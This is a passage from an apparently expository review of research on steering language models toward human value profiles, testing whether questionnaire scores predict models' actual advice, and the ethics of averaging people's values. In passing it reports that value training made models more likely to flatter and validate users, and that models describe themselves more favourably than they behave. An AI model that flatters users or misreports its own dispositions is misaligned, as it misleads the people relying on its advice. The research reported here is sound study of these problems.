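A profile contains degrees as well as an order. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, examined whether models can express a value at a requested strength, from −2 (strongly rejects) to +2 (strongly values). They first had to measure strength. When several language models scored the same texts directly, 48% of the texts got a positive score from one model and a negative score from another. Kim and colleagues therefore had models compare texts instead. If text *i* has strength *θᵢ*, the probability that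 it ranks above text *j* is

e^*θᵢ* / (e^*θᵢ* + e^*θⱼ*).

They chose the strengths that best fitted many such comparisons, which cut disagreements about sign to 29%. A model scores a new answer by ranking it among texts of known strength.

They then gave ten models 500 questions with different instructions. Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted a lot in both directions, while Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet shifted little, especially when asked to reject benevolence or universalism. Conformity hardly moved in either direction, as in Nie's study. Hedonism rose when requested but was hard to lower. Security was already high in most models, so it mainly went down. The same number in a profile therefore changes behaviour by different amounts depending on the value and the model, and a developer would have to calibrate each combination.

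Models had more trouble expressing several values at once. When Kim and colleagues requested five values at strengths of +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2, the value at +2 largely determined the result. Negative requests weakened values but rarely reversed them. With universalism at +2, the models sometimes expressed less conformity than usual even when the instructions asked for more. An assistant that tried to follow the worker's whole profile could therefore follow mainly the worker's top value.

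These tests used single answers, but a decision about a sick parent may take a long conversation. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) staged ten-turn conversations between a steered assistant and a second language model playing the user. By default, all three assistants favoured universalism over power and self-direction over security. When the assistant and the user favoured opposing values, the side that matched this default usually won. Many effects that looked successful in the first turns faded or reversed later. The effects of activation steering lasted longer than those of prompting, but steering made some conversations less coherent.

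A worker who ranks security first might therefore get cautious advice at the start and more adventurous advice an hour later. Real users might push harder or more subtly than a language model playing a user. Even so, a developer who checked only the first answer would miss this change.

### Moving one value moves others

According to Schwartz's theory, values are connected, so changing one of them in a model may change its neighbours and opposites too. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, measured these side effects. They had four models judge actions in thousands of everyday situations before and after steering. If *v* is the target value and *w* another value, the side effect on *w* is

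average change in *w* / |average change in *v*|.

Each side effect is the change in another value divided by the change in the target value, which makes strong and weak interventions comparable. If steering towards security raises security by 0.20 and conformity by 0.10, and lowers stimulation by 0.06, the side effects are +0.5 for conformity and −0.3 for stimulation.

A value's average can stay the same even if the value rises in half the situations and falls in the rest. Chen and Shen therefore also correlated the changes across situations. If conformity rises and falls in the same situations as security, the two are coupled, even if conformity's average doesn't change. Chen and Shen call the overall amount of coupling the value alignment tax.

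They conclude that interventions with similar success can have very different taxes. For prompting, the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the overall tax ranged only from 0.09 to 0.15 and typically varied by 0.01 or 0.02 between repetitions. Training gives a clearer example. When they used DPO to reduce the priority Qwen3-4B gave to power, one version achieved a gain of 0.120 with a tax of 0.126. The final version, after almost three times as much training, showed less of the intended change (a gain of 0.109) and more coupling (a tax of 0.158).

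Conformity, tradition and security were often the most strongly coupled values. Chen and Shen treat all such movement as a drawback because it makes steering less precise. But people who value tradition more also tend to value conformity more, so a method that aims for a humanlike profile should produce some coupling. Coupling becomes a problem when it changes a value that already had the right score, for instance when an attempt to respect the worker's concern for security also makes the assistant more deferential to what relatives expect.

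Training a value can also change behaviour that the list of values doesn't cover. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models to express one of 15 traits, such as empathy, honesty or curiosity. They chose not to use Schwartz's values, whose questionnaire items assume a person with wishes for their own life. Training one trait increased related traits and sometimes contrasting ones. Positive traits made the models safer, but every trait made them sound more human and made them more likely to validate and flatter the user. None of the measures based on Schwartz's values would detect these last two effects. The worker might enjoy talking to a flattering assistant but get worse advice from it, because someone about to give up an income needs to hear the plan's flaws.

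### One person, one country or everyone

The same techniques work with a profile of one user, one country or a whole population. Yao and colleagues tried national targets as well as targets of their own. They averaged answers to the 21 portrait items in the European Social Survey and converted them to a scale from −1 to 1. Training reduced Alpaca's distance to the British target from 3.30 to 2.24, to the French target from 3.38 to 2.52, and to the Dutch target from 3.17 to 2.41.

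Each trained model was still farther from its own target than any two of the three countries were from each other. The differences between the published averages add up to 0.93 between the United Kingdom and France, 0.93 between the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, and 1.24 between France and the Netherlands. The two scales also don't match, because a national average of 0 means that people are in the middle of the scale on a value, whereas a label of 0 means that an answer has nothing to do with that value.

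Even a perfect national model would do little for the worker.

| Country | Benevolence | Security | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.652 | 0.436 | 0.216 |
| France | 0.621 | 0.408 | 0.213 |
| Netherlands | 0.566 | 0.339 | 0.227 |

All three versions would lean towards the parent by almost the same amount, whichever value the worker put first. Consistent with this, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that giving the model a user's age, gender, party and ethnicity brought its answers no closer to the user's values. Group profiles are better at describing groups than individuals. When Kim and colleagues gave three models value profiles of American demographic groups, the models predicted each group's most common answer to opinion questions 56% to 59% of the time, compared with 51% to 57% when given only the group's name.

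A pooled target is an average, so it may also describe nobody, as in the example of a population split between benevolence and achievement. One alternative is a mixture of models. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) prompted models to act as people with a single dominant value and combined them into artificial populations. They noted that up to 53% of people have no dominant value. The populations resembled people most closely when an unprompted model represented this group, with an average similarity of 83 out of 100, compared with 79 when each value had an equal share.

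Yehudai and colleagues built these populations to simulate psychological experiments, where disagreement between members is useful, but an assistant has to give the worker an answer. With a mixture, it could pick one member's advice at random, present several members' advice, or merge it all, though merging brings back the average. Any target built on a fixed list also leaves out whatever the list leaves out, and *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) warns that such systems may over-represent some cultures' moral perspectives. Whether averaging is fair to the people who disagree is a question for step 6.

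Using individual profiles avoids averaging people's values, but it is practical with only some of these methods. BaseAlign needs a new training run for each target, with five passes through the data at about 12 hours each, which is too slow to repeat for millions of users. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system covers every possible profile by combining 19 adapters on demand, and prompting takes even less computation.

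### The risks of stored profiles

An assistant that adapts to a user's values needs the profile each time it answers, so someone has to store it. A value profile can reveal more than the user meant to share. In Yehudai and colleagues' tests, models prompted with conservation or self-enhancement values agreed more with conservative political statements, and earlier research had found the same pattern in people. A company or government with access to a user's profile could guess the user's politics without asking.

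Poole and Jahanbakhsh think responsible use requires informed consent that users can withdraw. Their method makes withdrawal easier because the adapters contain nothing about any particular user, so deleting the profile removes the personal information. If a developer had trained a whole model towards one person's scores, the model itself would reflect the profile, and the developer would have to delete the model too.

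Consent is also harder to guarantee when there is no questionnaire. Kim and colleagues' system can estimate a profile from what people have written, so a company could build a user's profile from old conversations without the user noticing. Kim and colleagues forbid using the system for surveillance or political manipulation, but people could ignore that ban.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh also expect advice that fits someone's values to be more persuasive to that person. They didn't test this, but they argue that no change to the method could remove the risk, because the same fit makes advice helpful and a sales pitch effective. They suggest safeguards such as telling users when a system has tailored its content to their values. Suppose an assistant knows that the worker puts caring first, and describes a nursing home by how kindly its staff treat the residents. This may be what the worker needs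 to know. But a nursing-home chain that had the worker's profile could write the same paragraph to fill an empty bed, and the worker couldn't tell from the text who wrote it.

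## Measuring whether a model matches the human profile

After steering a model towards a value profile, a developer can check the result most simply by giving the model the questionnaire that people completed and comparing the scores.

When a person says that someone who looks after their family is "very much like me", they are summarising how they have lived. A language model has no family, and it may give the same answer because people often write such things or because its developer trained it to sound kind. Neither reason has to affect its advice. A match with the human profile is useful only if it extends to what the model writes for users. If a model scores like people on benevolence and security, its advice to the worker with the sick parent should give those two values about as much weight as people would. Researchers can therefore treat a questionnaire score as a prediction about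 the model's other output and test it.

### Which people the models resembled

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early check, sampled 1,000 answers from the GPT models of 2023 to each World Values Survey question and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries. GPT's answers were most similar to those from the United States and Uruguay, and least similar to those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less GPT's answers tended to resemble its national averages, with a correlation of −0.70 across 49 countries.

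A model can be closer to Americans than to any other population and still be far from them. GPT was an outlier from every human population on two of the four strongest patterns in the data. The later audit by Zhang and colleagues found that most models were farther from their nearest country than any two countries were from each other. The audit also sorted the survey's respondents into five types. The most common type, concentrated in English-speaking countries and East Asia, made up 37.1% of people, while the type closest to current models made up only 10.5%. It is therefore too simple to say that newer models have Western values.

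Researchers have also asked models to answer as people from particular countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier test of five GPT models, whose default answers all resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries in the later versions, but didn't remove the Western default. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) put similar questions about 40 countries to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus. These models were better at placing a country's values than at tracking how they had changed. Such tests measure knowledge, so a model could describe Nigerians' values perfectly and still give a Nigerian user advice that suits an American.

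Other studies found that models understate moral differences between cultures. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, gave a 36-item version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to six Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 models and had each answer 50 times as a member of each of 19 cultures. Mistral 7B's answers differed significantly between cultures on only two items, but Qwen 2.5 7B's differed on 34, so models don't always give similar answers across cultures. The larger Qwen model matched people less well than the smaller one. Even significant differences may not match those between people, because when a model answers almost identically every time, differences that are tiny or in the wrong direction can be significant.

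Prompting a model in another language doesn't solve the problem either. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked one multilingual model for moral judgements in several languages. Its answers varied with the language but didn't reproduce the moral differences between countries, and they best matched the judgements of rich Western countries.

All these results apply to particular versions of models. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) repeated the test of GPT models with newer ones. It records the date of each run because companies can change a model without changing its name.

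### When a model reproduces the value circle

A model could match people's average scores without relating values to one another as people do. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) tested for both kinds of match with the 57-item portrait questionnaire. They used GPT-4-0314, Gemini 1.0 Pro, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models, and ran each prompt 300 times.

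With the plain instructions, GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first, although people rank it 16th of the 19 values. It ranked caring for close others 18th, although people rank it first. None of the models produced the circular pattern of correlations between values that is found in human data.

Rozen and colleagues then added a "value anchor", an instruction to answer as a person who emphasises one value, such as protecting nature. They used a different anchor for each of the 19 values. With these anchors, the models' average rankings correlated with the human ranking at 0.75 to 0.85. The maps of how values relate also came much closer to the human map. The misfit, which is 0 for identical maps, was 0.42 to 0.92 with the plain prompt and 0.10 to 0.23 with the anchors.

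The anchors worked because the models usually scored the named value highest, its neighbours on the circle slightly lower, and opposite values lowest. The prompt named only one value, so the models had to supply the rest of the pattern. This is good evidence that they had learned how values correlate in people, but not that an unprompted model has a human profile. The circle appeared only when a model played many different people, and a model that gives the same answers every time has no correlations between values to measure.

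### Answers that ignore the question

Models sometimes favour one end of a rating scale whatever the question. Reverse-keyed items can reveal this. "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" both measure anxiety, but an anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe an answer as

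*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + error,

where *m* is the middle of the scale, *θ* is the trait and *b* is the response bias. The key *k* is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reversed ones. Half the difference between the average answers to the two kinds of item, added to *m*, estimates the trait. Half their sum, minus *m*, estimates the bias. On a scale from 1 to 5, two respondents might answer as follows.

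| | Ordinary items | Reversed items | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious person | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Model that tends to agree | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |

A questionnaire with only ordinary items would give both a score of 4.

Meyer and colleagues gave personality and risk questionnaires to 56 models. On the personality questionnaire, bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. Five models, most of them small, gave the same number for all 300 items. The ten commercial models were less biased than the others but more biased than people.

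Schwartz's portraits contain no reversed items, so nobody can separate *b* from the values in the raw scores. Centring helps, because it subtracts any bias that is equal for all items. Meyer's result is therefore a stronger objection to models' raw value scores than to their centred ones. But if a model answers nearly everything with the same number, its centred profile is mostly noise.

Centring can't remove a bias towards answers that make the model look good. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports earlier evidence that models describe their personalities more favourably as they answer more questions, by up to 1.2 standard deviations. The effect is larger in more capable models. If the same thing happens with values, a model will rate benevolence too high and power too low. This will make it look more like people, who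 also put benevolence first and power last.

### Questionnaire scores and realistic answers

Song and colleagues tested whether models' questionnaire scores carry over to everyday requests. They gave the 40-item and 21-item versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire to eight open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. For comparison, they used the 520 answers to real questions in Value Portrait, which relies on people's own value profiles to link each answer to particular values.

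The models didn't rate these answers. Song and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to write them. If *P*(*r* | *s*) is the probability of answer *r* to question *s*, the model's score for a value is

average over questions of [average of log *P*(*r* | *s*) over the answers associated with that value].

They then ranked the ten values by each method and correlated the rankings.

| Comparison | Average correlation | Range across models |
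|---|---|---|
| 40-item and 21-item portraits | 0.74 | 0.42 to 0.94 |
| 40-item portraits and realistic answers | 0.31 | −0.08 to 0.72 |
| 21-item portraits and realistic answers | 0.28 | −0.11 to 0.64 |

The two questionnaires agree well with each other, but neither predicts well which realistic answers a model favours. In all eight models, power ranked higher and hedonism lower in the realistic answers than in the 40-item portrait questionnaire. A developer could easily mistake the agreement between the questionnaires for evidence of a stable profile.

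Song and colleagues attribute this to models recognising what a questionnaire item measures. A description of someone who wants to be rich clearly concerns power, and a model trained to be helpful and harmless can respond to that topic, whereas advice to a lonely person contains no such cue. When asked which value an item measured, the models scored about 0.7 on the portraits, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.09 on the realistic answers.

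Models may recognize which value a questionnaire item measures from its obvious wording. To test this explanation, researchers gave the models portraits rewritten as concrete habits. If the models had been relying on obvious wording, their ratings of items about the same value should become less alike. The share of variation in a model's ratings explained by the value behind each item fell from 53% to 43%, but it fell in only five of the eight models, and chance could explain the change (*p* = 0.078). In the same experiment with a personality questionnaire, the drop was much clearer, from 49% to 24%. Recognition is therefore a plausible explanation for the value scores, though the evidence is stronger for personality.

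The gap also appeared when models played a role. Song and colleagues told seven models to answer as people of a certain age, gender, education or political leaning, and compared the changes with real differences in the European Social Survey. On a scale from −1 (opposite changes) to 1 (the same pattern of changes), the models averaged 0.60 on the 40-item portrait questionnaire and −0.03 in the realistic answers. A model told to be right-wing shifted in the same direction as real right-wing people on the questionnaire (0.70) but in roughly the opposite direction in the realistic answers (−0.69), so a developer who used the questionnaire to check this prompt would have approved it.

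Some of the disagreement may come from the realistic test itself, because some of Value Portrait's links between answers and values are probably accidental. With only ten values to compare, a single model's correlation also has to exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance, and only Qwen 2.5 72B's did. The links still contain information about people, because value labels explained more of the variation in human ratings of these answers than chance would. However, the labels explained no more of the variation in the models' probabilities than chance would. The study is good evidence against relying on a questionnaire alone, but it doesn't establish the models' true profiles.

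### Ratings, choices and free answers

A questionnaire and a conversation differ in both topic and format. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) kept the topic fixed by presenting the same 5,144 situations in several formats. The situations included everyday dilemmas and conflicts about the use of AI. They tested 35 configurations, each an open model with fixed settings.

- For ratings, the model sees one possible response at a time and says how far it endorses it.
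- For choices, the model picks between two responses, then picks again with their order reversed.
- For free answers, the model sees only the situation and writes its own response.

Each configuration also completed the 40-item portraits, which don't correspond to the situations. Chetvergov and colleagues used other language models to identify the values in the responses, then compared how each configuration ranked the ten values in each format.

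| Comparison | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free answers | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free answers | 0.43 |
| Questionnaire and free answers | 0.04 |

Ratings predicted choices fairly well. In the 17 configurations with usable data, the higher-rated response was typically chosen about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Free answers were harder to predict, and the questionnaire barely helped.

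In one situation, GLM-4.7's answers differed by test format. It gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but a different response won all eight of its comparisons. When the model wrote its own answer, it focused on legal options, safety and regaining control. If the worker's assistant behaved like this, a developer could conclude that it favoured the parent, the job or neither, depending on the test format.

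The order of the options affected choices in all 18 configurations with enough data to test. Some configurations picked the first option too often and others too rarely, with rates from 39% to 66%. The typical bias was only about two percentage points, but even a small bias can decide the result when two responses are almost equally attractive, as in a good dilemma. Asking each question in both orders shows which choices stay the same.

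The low correlations with free answers are less certain than the order effects, because they depend on identifying values in text. One automatic method found no value in almost half of the free answers, while another found several values in nearly all of them. Human annotators agreed only moderately. No configuration had enough usable value labels in all four collections of situations to meet the study's standard for comparing profiles. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore conclude that the evidence doesn't support a single profile across formats, but this doesn't show that models lack one.

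These format effects also complicate Zhang and colleagues' audit, which compares models' answers to queries with people's survey answers. Some of the distance between models and people may come from the difference in tasks.

### Why a stable ranking doesn't show a match

Even if scores change with the test, the same models might always score highest. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) examined this with 20 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They wrote 224 scenarios with two legitimate options each. One set contrasts religious authority with secular views, and the other contrasts obedience with personal freedom and equality. These axes come from Inglehart and Welzel's work, not from Schwartz's values. A model's score is the share of secular or freedom-oriented options it picks.

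The scenarios covered seven themes and gave the model one of four roles. Models picked the secular or freedom-oriented option 57% of the time when acting as an agent, 62% when choosing for someone, 67% when advising and 80% when judging another person's behaviour. The theme affected their choices almost as much, with 76% for family and 55% for science. Switching from English to Russian typically changed scores by only about three points.

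The models' rankings were more stable than their scores. The rankings agreed across roles and themes more than expected by chance, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, but models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places. The average correlation between rankings in different roles was 0.65 for the freedom scenarios and 0.35 for the religious ones.

A developer trying to match people needs the scores as well as the ranking. Suppose people pick the freedom-oriented option 70% of the time in both roles, and three models answer as follows.

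| Model | As an agent | Judging someone else |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 72% |
| B | 60% | 82% |
| C | 70% | 92% |

C ranks first and A last in both roles, but the model closest to people changes from C to A. As an agent, C matches people exactly and A is 20 points away. When judging someone else, A is 2 points away and C is 22. Real people's answers might also change with the role, but Didenko and colleagues didn't give the scenarios to people, so their results don't show which model is closest to people.

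Another weakness is that Didenko and colleagues kept the options in a fixed order in the main test. The secular or freedom-oriented option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify it, so a model that tends to pick the second option would seem more secular and freedom-oriented than it is. They report that a pilot found no substantial order effects, but the pilot's records don't include the size of the effects or the models tested.

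### Giving people and models the same task

Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested both people and models in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*. They asked 35 people living in 22 countries to sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority. Each column held a fixed number of statements, with eight in each end column and 28 in the middle one. Twelve models ranked the same statements, and the researchers used those ranks to place the statements in the same columns.

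Forced sorting prevents a respondent from agreeing with everything, because putting one statement higher means putting another lower. But it has the same drawbacks as Rokeach's ranking survey.

Zheng and colleagues found three broad viewpoints in the people's sorts, which they named Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty and Accountability. They then compared each model's average order with the viewpoint it most resembled. The typical correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33, so the models, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered the statements quite differently from the people in the study.

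Zheng and colleagues put more emphasis on a second comparison, in which they mapped how the statements relate to one another. The match was again weak, with a highest correlation of 0.37. This result is harder to interpret because the human map comes from differences between viewpoints, while each model's map comes from differences between its ten repeated sorts. If a model barely changes its answers, its map reflects whatever small variation remains. Two Qwen models gave the same order every time, so they had no map.

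How consistently a model repeated its sorts did not predict how closely its map matched the human one. At the lowest randomness setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro's repeated sorts correlated at 0.997, but its map had almost nothing in common with the human map. GPT-5.1's sorts correlated at only 0.47, yet its map was the closest match. When Zheng and colleagues rephrased the instructions, GPT-5.1's average order changed so much that it correlated with the original at just 0.10 to 0.30. A poor match under one wording is therefore weak evidence about how the model would compare under another. The human sample is also too small to represent a population.

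Scenario items validated on people, such as those in Value Portrait, are closer to what assistants do. But labels based on people's profiles measure something different from labels based on the text, and Chetvergov and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two. An answer can appeal to ambitious people without expressing ambition, so a developer has to decide whether to target the values that the model's answers express or the values of the people they appeal to.

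A more radical alternative is to derive a system of values from models' own language. Biedma and colleagues tried this in *Beyond Human Norms* (2024), using descriptions that models generated. Psychologists once looked for personality traits in a similar way, by collecting the words people use to describe each other. This approach might reveal differences between models that Schwartz's list misses, such as how readily they defer to instructions, but it can't show a match with people unless researchers also measure people on the same dimensions. A questionnaire designed for models also may not predict what they do. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* built one and still found a gap between self-description and behaviour across 25 models.

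### Which check supports which claim

| Claim | Suitable check |
|---|---|
| The model knows how values go together in people | Have it answer a questionnaire as many different people, and compare the correlations |
| The model knows what people in a country value | Have it predict their survey answers |
| One model is more secular than another | Compare both across many roles and themes, with the options in both orders |
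| The model favours one value over another when forced to choose | Give it realistic choices in both orders |
| The model's advice weighs values as people would | Compare its free answers with people's answers to the same requests in the same role |

Only the last check directly tests whether an assistant's advice matches a human profile, and none of these studies carried it out in full. Researchers would have to ask people what they would advise the worker, not just how much they value benevolence. Readers who didn't know which answers came from a model could then judge how much weight each answer gave to the parent and to the job.

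A developer would also need to decide in advance how closely a model must match the human profile. One standard is the difference between two random halves of the human sample, since even a perfect copy of the population would differ from a sample by chance. Matching the average isn't enough, because when people disagree, the average can suit very few of them.

Regular checks would be useful even without an agreed standard. *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* describes a proposal to put World Values Survey questions to AI systems repeatedly, in a standard form, and compare the answers with those of national samples. Regulators could then see when a new version answers differently and examine whether its advice has changed too.

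The check also has to be separate from the training. If a developer trains a model on the portraits and then tests it on the portraits, a perfect score may show only that the model has learned the answers. Nie and colleagues easily trained models to give chosen questionnaire ratings, but this training mostly had a modest effect on the models' judgements.

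## Whether measured values should decide what AI does

Suppose a perfect survey found that most people value tradition, and developers could make a model follow this priority exactly. The developers would still need a reason to do it. Step 6 of the argument is the claim that the survey result is itself a reason.

In the eighteenth century, David Hume complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how one leads to the other. Philosophers call this the is–ought gap. To get from a survey to an alignment target, a developer has to cross it:

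1. People value tradition.
2. AI should promote what people value.
3. Therefore, AI should promote tradition.

A survey can establish the first line but not the second, because even if every respondent agreed with the second, that would only show what people believe.

The gap is easy to miss because "value" has more than one meaning. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, note that philosophers generally use the word for what ought to be promoted, while one definition from technology design uses it for what is important to people in their lives. Schwartz's theory uses the second meaning, so it treats no value as inherently good or bad. Yao and colleagues therefore relied on a judgement that the theory doesn't contain when they gave their chatbot a target of 1 for benevolence and 0 for power.

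### Four ways to bridge the gap

A democrat could defend the second line by pointing out that AI affects almost everyone. Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that people have a right to contribute to discussions about technologies that profoundly affect them. A representative survey includes people who would never write to a company or attend a public meeting, and counts their answers the same as anyone else's.

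People who complete a value questionnaire are describing themselves, usually without knowing that a developer might use their answers to steer a chatbot. Unlike voters, they haven't heard opposing arguments and can't reverse the decision at the next election. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) warn that an altruist who runs an AI system for society's benefit becomes a dictator if they misjudge what society wants, or society changes its mind, and no democratic process can correct them.

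Respect for each user is a better reason in cases like the worker's, because people are entitled to run their own lives by values that others consider mistaken. This reason doesn't require the worker's values to be correct or popular, but it doesn't apply to the parent's case. It supports only what Korinek and Balwit call direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, and not social alignment, which also takes into account everyone else the system affects.

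A third defence treats people's values as evidence about what is good. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) suggest that human values capture collective wisdom about what matters in life. A result by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet shows how strong such evidence could be. If 1,001 people judge which of two priorities is better, and each has an independent 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time.

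If each person has a 45% chance of being right, however, the majority will be wrong more than 99.9% of the time. People who grew up in the same society also tend to share its mistakes, so their judgements aren't independent. The men who once approved of duelling had mostly learned to do so from each other. Gabriel and Ghazavi give a recent example, the Moral Machine experiment, in which millions of people judged moral trade-offs faced by self-driving cars. People in poorer countries tended to give more weight to the lives of people with higher status. Many people hold this view, but it is hard to justify.

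Finally, a widely accepted compromise may deserve support because it is stable. People who will never agree on religion or politics can still agree on rules for a system they all use, which gives them less reason to fight for control of it. This is a strong reason if AI becomes very powerful. But a stable compromise can be unjust, particularly to people too weak to upset it. A value scale is also poorly suited to finding a compromise, because it measures what people consider important, while a compromise depends on what they can tolerate. Two people who give tradition opposite scores may both accept an assistant that doesn't mention religion unless someone else does.

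### Combining people who disagree

Even if one of these defences succeeds, developers still have to decide what to do when people's values differ. Suppose half of a population scores tradition one point above their personal average and self-direction one point below it, and the other half does the reverse. The mean is 0 for both values, which describes nobody, as with the earlier average of the benevolence-first and achievement-first rankings.

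The table compares four ways of choosing a profile for the AI. The mismatch is the sum of the squared differences between the AI's two scores and the user's. With the mean profile, every user has a mismatch of 1² + 1² = 2. A user given the other half's profile has a mismatch of 2² + 2² = 8.

| Profile the AI follows | Average mismatch | Users matched to within half a point on both values |
|---|---|---|
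| The mean | 2 | None |
| One half's profile, for everyone | 4 | Half |
| A profile drawn at random from the population | 4 | Half |
| Each user's own profile | 0 | All |

The mean always has the smallest average squared difference of any fixed profile, so it does well on the first measure, but it is the worst of the four on the second. For example, if a user asks whether to give up a job abroad to take over the family shop, an assistant with the mean profile has no reason to lean either way, although every member of the population would lean one way or the other.

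Drawing profiles at random preserves the distribution of views, but leaves it to chance whether a user gets suitable advice. An assistant can preserve the distribution more usefully by explaining how people with different priorities would see the choice. Personalising does best in the table if the profiles are accurate, but it can't be used for shared decisions. For example, if a school uses an AI system to draft its dress code, every pupil gets the same code.

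The result can also depend on whether each person or each country counts equally. If 80% of people put tradition first in a country of 90 million, and 10% do in a country of 10 million, the same scores of +1 and −1 give national averages of +0.6 and −0.8. The combined average is +0.46 if each person counts equally and −0.1 if each country does, so the weighting would change which way the AI leans. Counting countries equally stops a few populous ones from dominating, but it gives each resident of the small country nine times the influence of a resident of the large one. The survey data can't determine which weighting is fair.

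The best-known theoretical argument for a weighted average comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain how alignment researchers use it. Suppose that every person, and the AI, ranks uncertain outcomes by expected utility, and that the AI prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* whenever everybody does. Harsanyi proved that the AI's utility must then be

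*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*),

where *U*ᵢ is person *i*'s utility and *w*ᵢ a fixed weight. He added that the weights should be equal, because someone who didn't know which person they would turn out to be should consider each equally likely.

The theorem doesn't justify averaging value scores, because it concerns how much people want particular outcomes, and a score of +1 for tradition doesn't measure that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject the assumption that people can always weigh their values on a single scale, and the earlier example of the pork taboo illustrates their point.

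Voting on rankings leads to a different difficulty, which Condorcet also discovered. Suppose that three people rank three values as follows:

- security, benevolence, tradition
- benevolence, tradition, security
- tradition, security, benevolence

If, among three people, two rank security above benevolence, two rank benevolence above tradition, and two rank tradition above security, the majority's ranking is circular. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a few modest conditions and always produce a consistent ranking, unless one person dictates the result. Averaging ratings avoids the circle, but it assumes that a point on one person's scale means as much as a point on another's.

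Korinek and Balwit propose aligning AI only with the rankings on which society generally agrees. If people agree that A is better than B and C but disagree about B and C, the system should rank A first and treat the order of B and C as unsettled. They expect larger groups to agree on less. This approach might keep benevolence above power when applied to the pan-cultural hierarchy, but it would leave open how to weigh benevolence against security, which the worker needs to know.

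### A majority that ranks equality low

Suppose 90% of a population gives equal treatment of an ethnic minority a centred score of −1, and the other 10%, who are the minority, give it +2. A landlord asks an AI assistant to help choose between tenants.

The average is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −0.7, so an assistant that followed it would treat equality as a low priority, even when a tenant from the minority asked for help with a complaint. The minority can't change this by caring more about equality, because each member would need a score of +9 to bring the average up to 0, and centred scores on a six-point scale are always below 5.

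Counting countries equally helps the minority only if it is a majority in another country. If it makes up a tenth of every country, each national average is −0.7, and so is the combined average. An assistant that drew profiles at random would give equality a low priority in nine answers out of ten. Personalising the answers would help tenants from the minority write better complaints, but it would also help the landlord turn them away.

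Limits on personalisation can protect the tenants, but those limits can't come from the same scores. Korinek and Balwit see rights as a common way for societies to record what they agree on while leaving other choices open. One of their examples is avoiding active discrimination against minorities, which they say society will generally support even if a small fraction disagrees. In the tenants' case, 90% disagree, so a right that rested on agreement would disappear where the minority most needed it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list other ways to deal with majorities that exclude people, such as giving extra weight to those who are worst off. A developer who adopts one of these has to defend it as a moral principle, whatever the majority's scores are.

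The scores can still warn developers where a limit is most likely to matter. But many people in the majority may rank equality below family and safety and still oppose turning someone away because of their ethnicity, so a developer would have to ask about discrimination directly to distinguish low priority from hostility.

### When values change

Smart and colleagues judged that 53% of the alignment papers they reviewed treated values as static. Their annotators agreed on this question only 51% of the time, so the figure is very rough. But developers who train a model once on a set of scores are treating values as static in practice, even if they believe values change.

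Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people's preferences change for different reasons. Some people learn new facts, and an AI system could try to serve the preferences they would have if they were better informed. Others change gradually, or deliberately take up a new way of life, and then neither their earlier nor their later preferences are better informed. People also adapt to what is available. A woman whose family never let her study may give independence a low rating because she has stopped hoping for it. A questionnaire would record her answer accurately, and an assistant that followed it would give her reasons to accept her situation.

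An AI system that many people consult could also slow down change. Suppose that support for equal treatment would rise by 0.1 points a year without AI, and that AI advice based on an old survey pulls people back each year by 20% of the distance they have moved since then. If *d* is that distance, the next year's distance is

*d* + 0.1 − 0.2*d*.

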